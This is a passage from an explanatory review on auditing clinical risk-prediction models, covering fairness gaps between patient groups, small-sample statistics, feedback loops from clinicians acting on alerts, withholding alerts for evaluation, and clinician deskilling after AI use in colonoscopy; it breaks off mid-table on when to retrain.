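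Singh and colleagues found a similar effect in census data. A model they trained in Nebraska to predict who had public health insurance had an AUROC of 0.69 in Louisiana. Retraining it for everyone raised the AUROC to 0.73, but in one subgroup the retrained model scored 0.42, worse than chance. When they instead updated the model only for the people and variables that their test had singled out, it scored 0.75 overall and 0.66 in that subgroup. The size of the harm is uncertain because they chose the subgroup for the retrained model's poor performance there, and the interval around 0.42 ran from 0.25 to 0.59.

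Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues (2026), in *An empirical evaluation of the risks of AI model updates*, compared four update strategies on glucose readings from 496 children and young people with type 1 diabetes. They conclude that retraining on only the latest batch of data widened the gaps between groups, but their figures are mixed. The average sensitivity gap between younger and older patients was 17 points with that strategy and 12 when the model learned from all past data, while the gap between the sexes was 13 and 16 points, respectively. All the models were weak, with average AUROCs of 0.65 or less. The researchers also counted patients whose predictions kept flipping from one update to the next. These patients made up 5.4% of those from lower-income households and 3.6% of those from higher-income households, a difference that no accuracy measure would show.

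### Which gap to measure

Metric parity means that a performance measure has the same value in two groups. The gap is the disadvantaged group's value minus the other group's, and is ideally 0. However, a model usually cannot have parity on every measure at once.

In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) considered three reasonable requirements for a risk score: it should be calibrated within each group, patients who have the outcome should get the same average score in both groups, and so should patients who do not. They proved that a score can meet all three only if the groups have the same outcome rate or the score predicts perfectly. A score can approximately meet all three only if one of these conditions is approximately true.

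Suppose a third of the invented hospital's patients over 80 are high-risk, compared with a sixth of younger patients, and that the predictions of 2% and 20% are correct at every age. The model then flags 83% of the older patients who deteriorate and 67% of the younger ones. It also flags 29% of the older patients who stay well and 14% of the younger ones. The predictions contain no error for the hospital to correct. A trade-press report, *Equity signals from a deployed early warning model*, describes a warning system on a general internal medicine service that had similar sensitivity across social groups but lower specificity among the oldest patients. Higher risk at older ages might be enough to explain the lower specificity.

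Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, show that even the best possible model generally performs differently in groups whose data differ. They recommend also comparing the groups after reweighting them to a common mix of patients, as an auditor does to separate data drift from concept drift. In the example, older and younger patients with the same score deteriorate at the same rate, so reweighting removes the gap. Pfohl and colleagues add that neither comparison can be trusted if the data misrepresent the patients. The outcome label can also mislead. Obermeyer and colleagues, cited in *KAISEN*, found that a widely used algorithm gave Black patients lower scores than equally ill White patients because it used the cost of care as a stand-in for need.

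Since no model can satisfy every fairness measure, the hospital has to choose before the audit which one matters most, based on how staff use the score. For a sepsis alert, *KAISEN* gives priority to the gap between groups in missed cases at a fixed alarm rate, because a delay can kill. For a score that predicts death in intensive care, it gives priority to calibration, because doctors and families use the number itself. Correcting one measure may not help the other. In the paper's 48 simulated runs, recalibrating the model separately for each group improved calibration in 33 but narrowed the gap in error rates in only 19. Setting a separate alert threshold for each group narrowed that gap in all 48. But the hospital must then know each patient's group when the model runs, and treating patients differently by race or income raises legal and ethical questions.

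### Ten years of surgery on US veterans

The most detailed study of fairness drift in a clinical model is *Emerging algorithmic bias*, by a team from Vanderbilt University and the US veterans' health system. It covers 1,739,666 operations at veterans' hospitals nationwide. The researchers trained models on cases from 2013 to predict death, unplanned readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery. They used the structure of an American College of Surgeons risk calculator and left race out of the inputs. They then evaluated each model every quarter from 2014 to 2023, by sex and for Black and White patients, since other racial groups were too small.

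Each model ran in two versions, one locked and one recalibrated whenever Adwin detected that calibration had worsened across all patients. This happened twice for the mortality model, six times for the readmission model and four times for the pneumonia model.

Gaps already existed in the 2013 test data. The table gives the value for women minus the value for men, with 95% intervals.

| Outcome | Sensitivity (points) | Accuracy (points) | O/E ratio |
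|---|---|---|---|
| Death | +8.6 (−22.5 to +21.5) | +12.5 (+11.2 to +13.7) | −0.34 (−0.67 to +0.09) |
| Readmission | −13.8 (−22.2 to −7.3) | +9.6 (+8.0 to +11.3) | −0.08 (−0.20 to +0.05) |
| Pneumonia | −17.9 (−34.4 to −1.4) | +9.0 (+7.8 to +10.2) | −0.01 (−0.28 to +0.26) |

The readmission and pneumonia models again showed a conflict between measures, as they were more accurate for women but missed a larger share of the women who had the outcome than of the men who did. Women had these outcomes less often than men, and the researchers used one threshold for everybody, so the models flagged fewer women. The gaps between Black and White patients were smaller. Accuracy was 2.0 points higher for Black patients in the mortality model and 1.3 points higher in the pneumonia model, with no clear difference for readmission.

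Over the next ten years, most of the accuracy gaps that changed became wider, and updating had different effects on different gaps.

| Gap | Locked model | Updated model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy by sex, readmission | Widened | Back to about its initial size |
| Accuracy by sex, death | Widened | Widened less |
| Accuracy by sex, pneumonia | Widened | Widened about as much |
| Accuracy by race, pneumonia | Widened | Both groups improved, gap remained |
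| Calibration by sex, pneumonia | Narrowed | Stable, and larger than in the locked model |

The last row shows why the gap between groups is not enough to judge a model. In the locked pneumonia model, calibration stayed stable for women and worsened for men, so the two groups became more alike. Updating the model corrected the predictions for men more than for women, which left a larger gap than not updating it. Men were 91% of the patients, so a correction fitted to everyone mostly fits men. An auditor who looked only at the gap would have preferred the locked model, even though it was worse for men.

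Accuracy was initially higher for women, so the widening gaps by sex probably mean that it fell further for men. For pneumonia, accuracy fell further for Black patients, for whom it had started slightly higher. Calibration by race was mostly stable with or without updating, but the gaps for readmission and pneumonia widened in 2023.

The researchers call the study exploratory. They tested many gaps without correcting for the number of tests, although they used a stricter significance level of 1%. They also say the updates eased the growing accuracy gap between the sexes for pneumonia, but their test found no significant difference between the two versions (P = 0.73 to 0.75). Still, the study is good evidence that monitoring and updating a model for the whole population does not reliably keep its gaps stable.

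### What one quarter can reveal about a small group

The group of 600 patients at the invented hospital has 30 events a quarter. If the model is perfectly calibrated for them, the 95% interval for the O/E ratio runs from 0.71 to 1.42. The interval for sensitivity runs from 50% to 84%. The faulty oximeters moved the true O/E ratio to 1.43, and a quarterly test of that ratio would detect this only about half the time. A test of sensitivity would nearly always detect the fall to 33%, but it would miss a fall to 50% more than half the time.

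The smallest fall in sensitivity that an audit has about an 80% chance of detecting is roughly

2.8 × √( S(1 − S) / n )

where S is the sensitivity at launch and n the number of events in the group. For 30 events, that is 24 points. One quarter's audit therefore cannot clear the model for this group, and a report that lists "no significant difference" without the number of events is misleading. *KAISEN* reports the smallest detectable gap next to each result. In its simulated data, the average gap between age groups was 11 points and was not significant for any of 16 diseases, but the smallest detectable gap was 33 points.

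An audit cannot detect even an extreme difference in a very small group. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) calculates, for each group size, how lopsided the model's predictions must be for a test to detect bias. The invented model flags one patient in six, so if it flagged no one in a group of 16, the result would still be compatible with chance at the 5% level.

Even the veterans' system has this problem. It operated on about 3,700 women a quarter, and at the overall death rate of 1%, fewer than 40 would die within 30 days.

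Missing data on race make the groups smaller still. *Bias Delayed is Bias Denied?* (2025) uses the records of more than 5 million US patients to study delays in recording race. If the invented hospital records some patients' race only months after admission, the quarterly audit omits them, and the gap may change once their race is recorded. The auditor should therefore recalculate past gaps at each audit.

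### Getting more from few events

The simplest remedy is to pool several quarters. Over a year, the group of 600 a quarter has 120 events, the O/E interval narrows to between 0.84 and 1.19, and the margin for sensitivity falls to 8 points. But pooling delays the warning. If the new oximeters arrived at the start of the fourth quarter, the O/E ratio for the whole year would be only 1.08.

A CUSUM chart for each group also accumulates evidence over time, but it responds sooner than a yearly average. *Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI* (2025) applies one to sensitivity and finds that it quickly detects lasting falls in simulations. But a limit that works in one hospital may fail in another. *KAISEN* simulated three patient cohorts for each disease and set each chart's limit from the variation in its first eight windows. At the middle setting, all 27 false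 alarms came from one cohort, and seven of the eight missed shifts came from another, which had the highest limits because its baseline was the noisiest.

Auditors can also share strength between groups, a method that statisticians call shrinkage. It pulls each group's estimate towards the hospital average, and pulls harder when the group has few events. On the logarithmic scale of the O/E ratio,

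adjusted value = w × group value + (1 − w) × hospital value, with w = d² / (d² + s²)

Here s is the standard error of the group's value and d is the typical true difference between groups. For the group of 600, s is 0.18. If earlier audits suggest that groups usually differ by about 10%, d is 0.1 and w is 0.24, so shrinkage reduces the ratio from 1.43 to 1.09. Shrinkage prevents many false alarms about small groups, but here it would almost hide a real fault. If the ratio stayed at 1.43 for a full year, w would be 0.56 and the adjusted ratio would be 1.22.

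Shrinkage is most useful when the auditor combines traits, because the groups quickly become small. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) studied groups for whom equally good models give conflicting predictions. Three quarters of the groups defined by one trait were large enough for a reliable test, compared with 31% of those defined by two traits and none of those defined by three. The largest estimated effect was very uncertain. The study suggests shrinkage for groups with such uncertain estimates, and its simulations show that standard error rates are unreliable below about 200 patients.

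Oversampling helps when reviewers have to read charts. A random sample of 300 charts would include about 15 from the group of 600 and, on average, less than one of its events. Reading all 600 charts would take 150 hours at 15 minutes each. Reading the group's 100 flagged charts and 200 of its others would take half as long, but the margin of error for sensitivity would be 23 points instead of 17. Oversampling can't increase the group's 30 events a quarter, so if the hospital already records every death and transfer, it adds nothing, and only data from a longer period or from other hospitals can help.

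### Testing many groups

If the invented hospital tests three measures in each of 20 groups at the 5% level, about three of the 60 tests will be significant each quarter even if no gap has changed. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% level by the number of tests, as it does for repeated audits. The O/E ratio for the group of 600 would then be significant only if it fell outside the range 0.55 to 1.81.

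The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict than Bonferroni because it limits the expected share of false findings among those it reports. The auditor sorts the 60 p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05 × 1/60, the next with 0.05 × 2/60, and so on. The last p-value below its limit counts as a finding, and so do all the smaller ones. If the three smallest are 0.0005, 0.0012 and 0.0020, all three count, whereas Bonferroni would count only the first. The hospital can also test fewer groups by listing in advance the few it has a specific reason to worry about.

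A list of groups to check cannot include groups that nobody has thought of. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) used an algorithm to look for them. Using 223,228 chest X-rays and a model that detects an enlarged heart, they sorted the test images into 15 clusters by visual features and the model's predictions. Accuracy ranged from 0.61 to 0.92 across the clusters, compared with 0.80 to 0.94 across groups defined by recorded traits such as age, race and type of image. One of the worst clusters contained many patients with pacemakers. Some differences were unexplained, including a 24-point gap in sensitivity between two clusters with similar recorded traits.

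Part of the wider range comes from the method. In the worst cluster, sensitivity was 98% and specificity 2% because the model called nearly every image positive. An algorithm that groups images partly by the model's predictions tends to produce such clusters even when the model is sound. At the invented hospital, for example, a group made up of all the flagged patients has a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 0%.

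Neher and Wolfson (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance*, search by patient characteristics instead, which gives groups that a clinician can recognise. Their "unfairness tree" splits patients on the characteristic along which predictions and outcomes diverge most, then repeats the search within each resulting group. Each split is corrected for the number of characteristics tested. In data from a large heart attack trial, the tree repeatedly split on age, sex, blood pressure and severity of heart failure. Neher and Wolfson warn that the smallest groups may not reappear in new data.

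Search methods also differ in what they can find. In simulations for *FairTree* (2026), with 500 people per sample, one test kept high power when the disadvantaged group was only 20% of the sample. Another had low power at every group size, and the search tool SliceLine, on its default setting, found nothing in any of 24 conditions. Dolin and colleagues list identifying affected subgroups as an open problem.

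Whatever method an audit uses to find a suspect group, it needs different data to test that group, because a search through enough groups will always find one that looks bad. Singh and colleagues therefore use part of their data to find a group and the rest to test it, and they ignore groups below a minimum size that clinicians set in advance. If the invented hospital split a quarter's data in half, the test would include only 15 of the 30 events in the group of 600, and the margin for sensitivity would be 24 points. It could instead search one quarter's data and test the suspected group on the next quarter's, which would keep all 30 events but delay the answer by three months.

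## What happens to an audit when clinicians respond to the model?

Suppose the nurses in the invented hospital treat flagged patients early and prevent half of the deteriorations among them. The audit then shows 400 events against 600 predicted, a sensitivity of 50% and a positive predictive value of 10%. These figures are the same as in the concept drift quarter, when a new treatment protocol halved the flagged patients' risk. An auditor with only these figures cannot tell whether the model's predictions have become wrong or are helping nurses prevent deteriorations.

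If the protocol lowered the risk, 10% is now the correct prediction and the hospital should recalibrate. If the alerts lowered the risk, recalibration would remove that protection. Suppose the hospital sends an alert at a predicted risk of 15% or more. Scores recalibrated to 10% would trigger no alerts, the nurses would stop checking, and 400 high-risk patients would deteriorate in the next quarter instead of 200. The next audit would find 600 events against 400 predicted, and the hospital would raise the scores to 20% again. This cycle could repeat indefinitely, although each audit would be correct about the quarter it examined.

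A feedback loop can also settle on a misleading score. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) describes a patient whose risk is 50% without treatment and 10% with full treatment, where doctors treat in proportion to the score. Repeated refitting might settle on a score of 30%, which prompts a milder treatment that lowers the risk to 30%. Every audit would then find the score well calibrated, but the patient would get less treatment than an untreated risk of 50% calls for.

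*Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) cites the sepsis warning system TREWS, which reduced deaths and organ failure. Its alerts made clinicians more likely to order antibiotics, and they ordered them sooner. Clinicians' earlier experience with the alerts also affected how likely they were to respond. A locked model's effect on outcomes can therefore change as staff come to trust it more or less.

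Some predictions cause the outcome they forecast instead of helping to prevent it. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives the example of a forecast of death that leads doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment. Suppose a model gives 100 intensive care patients a 90% risk of death, although only half would die with full treatment. Doctors move 80 of them to comfort care and all 80 die, as do 10 of the other 20. That makes 90 deaths, as the model predicted. An audit that compares predicted and actual deaths would pass the model, although 40 of those patients might have lived with full treatment.

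### Which risk should the audit estimate?

A model fitted to records from before its launch estimates patients' risk under usual care, without alerts. To judge it fairly, an auditor needs to know what would have happened to flagged patients if nobody had acted on the alert, which is impossible to observe for patients who were treated.

In a later study, Feng and colleagues work through this problem for a model that predicts readmission within 30 days. After seeing the score, a clinician decides whether to book a follow-up appointment within five days. The researchers define positive and negative predictive value separately for each choice. For example, one positive predictive value is the share of patients flagged as high-risk who would be readmitted if nobody booked them an appointment. The raw figures are biased. If clinicians mostly book appointments for high-risk patients and the appointments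 prevent readmissions, the raw positive predictive value will be too low.

The researchers compared monitoring methods in 12 simulated settings, each with a sudden change in patients' risk. A monitor that ignored the clinicians' responses was the fastest to detect the change when it affected all patients, but was among the slowest in other settings. It was fast partly because positive predictive value had already dropped when clinicians began to act on the model, before the risk changed. Of the methods that allowed for the responses, a test for overconfident predictions in any patient group was consistently the most powerful. It also needs no estimate of how likely each patient was to get an appointment.

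The study lists other ways a readmission model can distort its own audit. Clinicians may consult it only for difficult patients. Emergency department staff may also be more likely to readmit a patient because an earlier score was high, which would make that score look correct.

### Flagged patients who went untreated

The easiest approach is to examine the patients whom the model flagged but nobody treated. Suppose that in the invented hospital, 1,500 of the 2,000 flagged patients receive early treatment, which reduces the number who deteriorate from 300 to 100. Of the 500 untreated patients, 100 deteriorate, or 20%, as the model predicted. If a new protocol had halved everyone's risk, only about 50 of the 500 would have deteriorated, a difference far too large to be chance.

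To calculate sensitivity, the auditor has to weight the untreated patients, because they are mostly low-risk. The model caught 100 of the 300 events among untreated patients, so the unweighted sensitivity is 33%. Only one in four flagged patients went untreated, so each untreated flagged patient should count as four. With these weights, the model caught 400 of 600 events, which gives the correct sensitivity of 67%.

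The weights work only if some patients of every kind go untreated. If the nurses treated 99% of flagged patients, 20 would remain untreated, each with a weight of 100, and about four of them would be expected to have an event. Feng and colleagues note that this problem grows as the model becomes more accurate, because clinicians have more reason to follow it.

The method also assumes that treated and untreated patients with the same score had the same underlying risk, which statisticians call conditional exchangeability. But nurses probably treat the patients who look sicker. Suppose the untreated 500 had a true risk of 14% and the treated 1,500 a risk of 22%, so that the average is still 20%. An auditor who saw 14% among the untreated patients would conclude that the model overestimated risk, when its 20% was correct for the whole group.

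The 2022 study by Feng and colleagues offers a way to relax this assumption. If the gap in risk between the untreated patients and all flagged patients stays constant over time, it cancels out when the auditor compares two periods. With a constant gap of 6 points, a fall from 14% to 4% among the untreated patients means that the risk of all flagged patients fell from 20% to 10%. But the gap often shrinks when risks fall. If the new protocol halved both risks, the untreated rate would fall from 14% to 7%, and the auditor would infer that the risk of all flagged patients fell by 7 points rather than 10.

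The researchers built a CUSUM chart for untreated patients on this basis. It tracks the relation between score and outcome, not sensitivity or AUROC, so it does not need weights. Its limits allow for changes in which patients go untreated, so a shift in treatment habits should not cause false alarms if one of the two assumptions holds. In simulations, the false-alarm rate was close to the intended 10% when the chart had enough initial data, but too high when it had too little.

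They also simulated three levels of clinician trust. With no trust, treatment did not depend on the score. With calibrated trust, patients were treated at a rate equal to their predicted risk. With over-trust, nearly all patients above a predicted risk of 50% were treated and almost none below it were. When the risk changed for patients at both ends of the scale, trust had little effect on the time to an alarm. When it changed mainly for high-risk patients, more trust delayed the alarm substantially, because few of those patients remained in the monitored group. The concept drift in the invented hospital is of this second type.

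In another simulation, clinicians changed whom they treated just as the risk changed, in a way that partly hid the change in risk. The chart's chance of detecting it fell by 30%. The researchers consider this timing unlikely, since clinicians would have to know exactly when the model began to fail. But a pandemic can change both the patients and the treatment decisions within weeks.

Their one test on real patients had this problem. They trained a model to predict nausea and vomiting after surgery on records from January 2018 to May 2019 at the University of California, San Francisco. They counted patients who received at least two anti-nausea drugs as treated and followed the rest from mid-December 2019. With the false-alarm rate set at 20%, the chart raised an alarm in late 2020, and its path suggested that the change had begun in May. The researchers suggest that the pandemic changed who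 had surgery and affected patients' general health, and that the anaesthesia department had changed how it gave anti-nausea drugs. A change in drug practice could also have altered which patients stayed in the monitored group, so the alarm might reflect a different selection of patients rather than a failing model. Nobody was using the model on these patients, so the test provides little evidence of how the chart performs when clinicians respond to a score.

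### Estimating what the treatment prevented

Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, instead add back the events that treatment prevented. They first show the size of the problem by simulating extra treatment for patients flagged by a published model. When the share of patients treated rose by 16 percentage points, apparent sensitivity was about 40% too low in relative terms and positive predictive value about 65% too low, although the model had not changed.

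Their correction needs an estimate of how many events the treatment prevents, and of how many more patients receive it because of the model. Then

events without the model = observed events + events prevented because of the model

sensitivity = 1 − (events among unflagged patients / events without the model)

positive predictive value = (events among flagged patients + events prevented) / flagged patients

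In the invented hospital, the treatment prevents 200 events among 1,500 patients who would not otherwise have received it. The corrected total is 600 events, so sensitivity is 1 − 200/600, or 67%. Positive predictive value is 400/2,000, or 20%. Negative predictive value, the share of unflagged patients who stay well, needs no correction if the model affects care only through its alerts. If some patients already received the treatment before launch, the auditor subtracts the events that the treatment prevented then.

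The audit's results depend on the estimate of the treatment's effect. An auditor who believed that the treatment prevented 100 events would calculate a sensitivity of 60% and a positive predictive value of 15%. To estimate the effect from records, the auditor has to adjust for every reason doctors treat some patients and not others, and no test can confirm that the list is complete.

Ansari and colleagues say that the effect often stays constant, so a hospital can estimate it once, before or after launch. Relying on that estimate is risky when drift occurs, which is what an audit is meant to detect. Suppose the alerts work and the hospital also adopts the new protocol. The protocol cuts the flagged patients' risk to 10%, and early treatment halves it again, leaving 100 events. If the auditor still adds back 200 events, positive predictive value comes out at 15% when the true figure is 10%,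 and the audit misses half of the drift. Assuming that treatment prevents a constant share of events, rather than a constant number, would give the right answer here.

Ansari and colleagues warn that the simpler approach of adding treatment to the model as an input can move its predictions further from the outcomes. Doctors are more likely to treat sicker patients, so an ordinary model tends to learn that treatment raises the risk.

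They also criticise the CUSUM on untreated patients because it becomes less effective as clinicians' trust in the model grows. This is only partly fair, since in the simulations trust delayed the alarm mainly when the change affected high-risk patients. Their stronger objection is that the chart can signal a change in performance but does not estimate its size. Their own method does estimate it, but only for yes-or-no outcomes and a single prediction per patient, so it does not cover a ward model that rescores patients every 15 minutes.

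### Withholding alerts from a random few

The most direct test is to keep calculating every score but hide the alert for a few flagged patients chosen at random. Because the choice is random, the auditor does not have to know why clinicians treat some patients and not others. The invented hospital, for example, could withhold 100 of its 2,000 alerts in a quarter.

| Flagged patients | Events if the alerts prevent half | Events if the new protocol halved the risk |
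|---|---|---|
| 1,900 with an alert | 190 | 190 |
| 100 without an alert | 20 | 10 |

If the protocol is the cause, the withheld group will have 12 or fewer events about four times in five, and a count that low is enough to rule out a 20% risk at the usual 5% significance level.

Weaker effects need many more patients. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, give a formula for the number of patients needed in each of two equal groups:

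N = 3.84 × s(2 − s) / (2d²)

Here s is the sum of the two event rates and d is the difference between them. For rates of 20% and 10%, N is 98. At that size the expected result only just reaches significance, so the test would detect the effect about half the time. An 80% chance of detecting it requires about twice as many patients. If the alerts prevented only a tenth of events, giving rates of 20% and 18%, N would be about 3,000. The hospital would have to withhold half of its alerts for nine months and would still miss the effect half the time. Gower-Winter and Krempl call such settings "regions of indistinguishability".

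Withholding alerts raises an ethical problem because, if the alerts work, the 100 patients will have about 10 more deteriorations without them. Ansari and colleagues object that once an alert has become part of standard care, its absence may put patients at risk. Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*, add that the usual justification for a randomised trial, uncertainty about which option is better, does not apply. If the score has proved helpful, withholding it puts patients at a known disadvantage, and if it has not, the hospital has no reason to use it.

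Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues reply that refusing to withhold a score can be the less ethical choice. Withholding it limits the harm to the patients who go without it, whereas a wrongly updated model harms everyone it scores. In the invented hospital, withholding the score leads to about 10 extra deteriorations in one quarter, compared with 200 in every quarter after a mistaken recalibration. The withheld group can also be a small share of a large population. For a score that predicts pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, they estimate from synthetic data that withholding the score from about 10,000 of 400,000 pregnancies over five years would be best for refitting it. Under their assumptions, the best number grows with the square root of the population, so a service with 4,000 pregnancies would have to withhold the score from about 1,000, or a quarter.

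The argument about uncertainty is also incomplete, because a score that helped at launch may have stopped helping. An audit that finds half as many events as predicted among flagged patients is a good reason to doubt that the score still helps. Some scores were never shown to help. The first Epic Sepsis Model ranked Michigan patients no better than chance once the researchers excluded scores calculated after clinicians had begun to act. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* notes that many AI early warning systems have had no effect on mortality.

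Chislett and colleagues judge whether it is ethical to withhold a model's score for some patients by how urgent the outcome is. They think a case can be made for withholding SPARRA, a Scottish score that estimates the risk of an emergency admission over the next year, because family doctors use it as one consideration among many and have time to act. They call withholding the Epic Sepsis Model's score a gross violation of research ethics, because its patients are already in hospital, may need treatment within minutes and cannot consent. Asking for volunteers does not solve the problem, because volunteers differ from other patients. Withholding the score from whole clinics or hospitals chosen at random lets each doctor use all the available information, but care then depends on where a patient lives.

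The ward alerts in the invented hospital are closer to the sepsis case, so permanently withholding alerts for a group of patients would be hard to defend. Withholding them for 100 patients in a single quarter is easier to justify if the analysis of untreated patients has left the question open, staff continue their usual observations, and somebody outside the project can stop it early.

### Silent running and comparison between sites

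In silent running, the model scores patients but clinicians do not see the results. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* recommends it before launch, to check the model's accuracy on local patients and estimate the number of alerts. Clinicians' responses to the scores cannot affect these measurements. But the test covers only the patients and treatments of that time, so it cannot show whether a later fall in measured performance is due to the alerts or to a new treatment protocol.

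A second silent period could show whether the alerts or the protocol had been preventing half the events. Switching off all alerts for a month would cover about 667 flagged patients, of whom 133 would deteriorate if the alerts had been responsible and 67 if the protocol had. That difference is more than large enough to distinguish the two explanations, but up to 67 more patients could deteriorate as a result. Planned downtime may provide similar evidence without a deliberate experiment. In five days without alerts, the hospital would admit about 110 patients whom the model would have flagged, roughly as many as in the withheld group. The auditor has to assume that those days were otherwise normal, which is doubtful if the whole record system was down.

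A hospital group can also compare sites. Suppose a sister hospital runs the same model without showing clinicians its alerts, and its high-risk patients also started with an event rate of 20%. If the rate falls to 10% at the invented hospital and stays at 20% at the sister hospital, the alerts are the likely cause. If it falls at both, the likely cause is something else. This comparison assumes that the two hospitals would have changed in the same way without the alerts. With only two sites, a new head nurse or a better-staffed intensive care team at one could account for the whole difference.

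Most studies compare results before and after a launch, so they cannot separate the effect of the model from other changes over the same months. A stepped-wedge trial, which randomises the order in which many sites switch on their alerts, makes it less likely that such changes coincide with the launches. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* finds only a handful of trials that randomised sites, including one of the CONCERN early warning system. Even in a randomised trial, other quality improvement work at the same sites may explain part of the gain.

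### Auditing what clinicians do with the output

All of these methods work better if the hospital records how staff respond. *Evaluating Prediction Model Impact Using Observational Data* (2026) separates the use of a model, the clinician's decision and the treatment the patient receives, because a clinician may change a recommendation and the ward may not carry out a decision. In the invented hospital, nurses might open 1,900 of the 2,000 alerts, doctors might order treatment for 1,600 patients, and 1,500 might receive it. If the number treated later fell to 800, these counts would show whether nurses were opening fewer alerts, doctors were agreeing with fewer of them, or the ward had run short of staff.

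Acknowledgement rates are easy to collect but also easy to misread, because a nurse can close an alert with one click to clear the screen. A time to action, such as the time from the alert to the first bedside check or antibiotic order, is harder to record without doing anything. The auditor should include unanswered alerts and treat them as slower than all the others. Otherwise the median time would improve whenever staff stopped answering the alerts they used to answer late.

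Alert fatigue is the tendency to respond less as alerts multiply. The invented hospital normally has about 22 alerts a day, which take about seven hours of nursing time if each check takes 20 minutes. In the quarter with data drift, the number doubled to 44 a day, or almost 15 hours. An auditor can compare response times on busy and quiet days, or for the first and tenth alerts of a shift. If response times lengthen as alerts increase, the hospital has a workload problem that recalibrating the predicted risks alone won't solve.

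An override is a clinician's decision not to follow the model. A falling override rate shows that behaviour has changed, but not whether the change is good. The alerts may have become more accurate, or staff may trust them more, with or without good reason. The hospital may also have started to require a written explanation for each override, which makes accepting the alert the quicker option. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* points out that high agreement between users and a model may reflect appropriate reliance or over-reliance.

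The outcomes of patients whose alerts were overridden help separate these. Suppose that nurses overrode 1,200 of 2,000 alerts soon after launch, and now override 500 of every 2,000.

| Quarter | Overridden alerts | Patients who then deteriorated | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soon after launch | 1,200 | 60 | 5% |
| Later, if nurses override only clear false alarms | 500 | 10 | 2% |
| Later, if nurses have stopped judging for themselves | 500 | 100 | 20% |

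Soon after launch, the nurses were good at recognising false alarms, since only 5% of the patients whose alerts they overrode deteriorated, against 20% of all flagged patients. A later fall from 5% to 2% would mean that they had become more cautious about overriding alerts, while a rise to 20% would mean that their overrides were no better than random.

An analysis of untreated patients is simplest when those patients are a fair sample of everyone with the same score, which happens only when the nurses' judgement adds nothing to the score. The better the nurses are at choosing whom to treat, the more the auditor has to know about their reasons.

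Over-reliance also affects patients whom the model does not flag. *From Algorithm to Bedside* describes automation bias, in which clinicians defer to an algorithm even when their own judgement would have been correct. In the invented hospital, 200 unflagged patients deteriorate every quarter. The auditor can measure how long staff took to call the intensive care team after these patients' first abnormal vital sign. If that time grows while the response to alerts stays fast, staff may be treating the absence of an alert as reassurance. The quarter when laboratory results arrived late provides a harder test, because the model gave 500 high-risk patients a score of 2%. The audit could check how many of them the nurses noticed anyway.

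### Do clinicians lose skill when the model is off?

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, where a standard measure of doctors' skill is the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that in late 2021 introduced an AI system for finding polyps. The system switched on automatically on some days and off on others, so the same 19 experienced doctors worked both with and without it.

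| Examinations | Number | At least one adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, three months before its introduction | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, three months after | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI, three months after | 734 | 25.3% |

The 6-point fall in examinations without AI, or about one patient in 17, has a 95% interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points and remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex.

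The study has no comparison centre that never used AI, so any other change over the same months could have contributed. One such change was that Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity for patients on their waiting lists. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors were busier and may have been seeing different patients. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the study did not record how long doctors spent withdrawing the endoscope, which strongly affects how much they find. Budzyń and colleagues argue that the later group included more men, in whom adenomas are more common. But its patients were also slightly younger, and adenomas are less common in younger people. The adjustment for age only separated patients under 60 from the rest.

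Detection also fell unevenly, by 15.1 points among the five female doctors and 2.9 points among the 14 male doctors. It fell most at the two centres that had started highest, as one would expect if their first three months had been partly good luck. The number of advanced adenomas per examination did not change. The study is a good reason to measure unaided performance, but it does not establish that AI caused the fall. It also does not show whether the doctors had lost skill or were paying less attention on days without AI.

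If the effect is real, it also distorts comparisons between care with and without a model. After AI was introduced, the share of patients found to have adenomas was 2.9 percentage points higher in examinations with AI than in those without. The share with AI was 3.1 points lower than the doctors' own results before the introduction, although that difference could be chance. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some of the benefit in randomised trials of AI may come from weaker performance in the group without it. Zhou replies that this is hard to support without knowing, for each trial, whether the doctors in that group had used AI before.

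The withheld group in the invented hospital could have the same problem. If nurses who are used to alerts have become slower to notice deterioration without one, 25 of the 100 patients might deteriorate instead of 20. The auditor would conclude that the model underestimates risk, even though the patients' risk under the care given before launch is still 20%.

To detect a loss of skill, the hospital needs a measurement from before launch, such as the time from a patient's first abnormal vital sign to the call to intensive care. It can repeat the measurement on patients whose model output is withheld from clinicians, or when the model is down. A radiology department can have its readers interpret a set of scans without AI each year. Results for individual clinicians will be imprecise, so the audit has to pool the whole team's. For example, a doctor who finds adenomas in 28% of 100 colonoscopies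 has a margin of error of about 9 points, which is too wide to detect a fall of 6 points.

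## When should an audit lead to retraining?

An audit may find that a model's predictions have become wrong, even after the auditor allows for how clinicians respond to its alerts. Retraining the model on newer data is one of seven possible responses, and it needs more data and testing than most of the others. The table lists them from smallest intervention to largest.

| Response | What changes | When it fits | Example |
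|---|---|---|---|
| Repair the data feed | The inputs | Data arrive late, altered or not at all | The invented hospital's late laboratory results |
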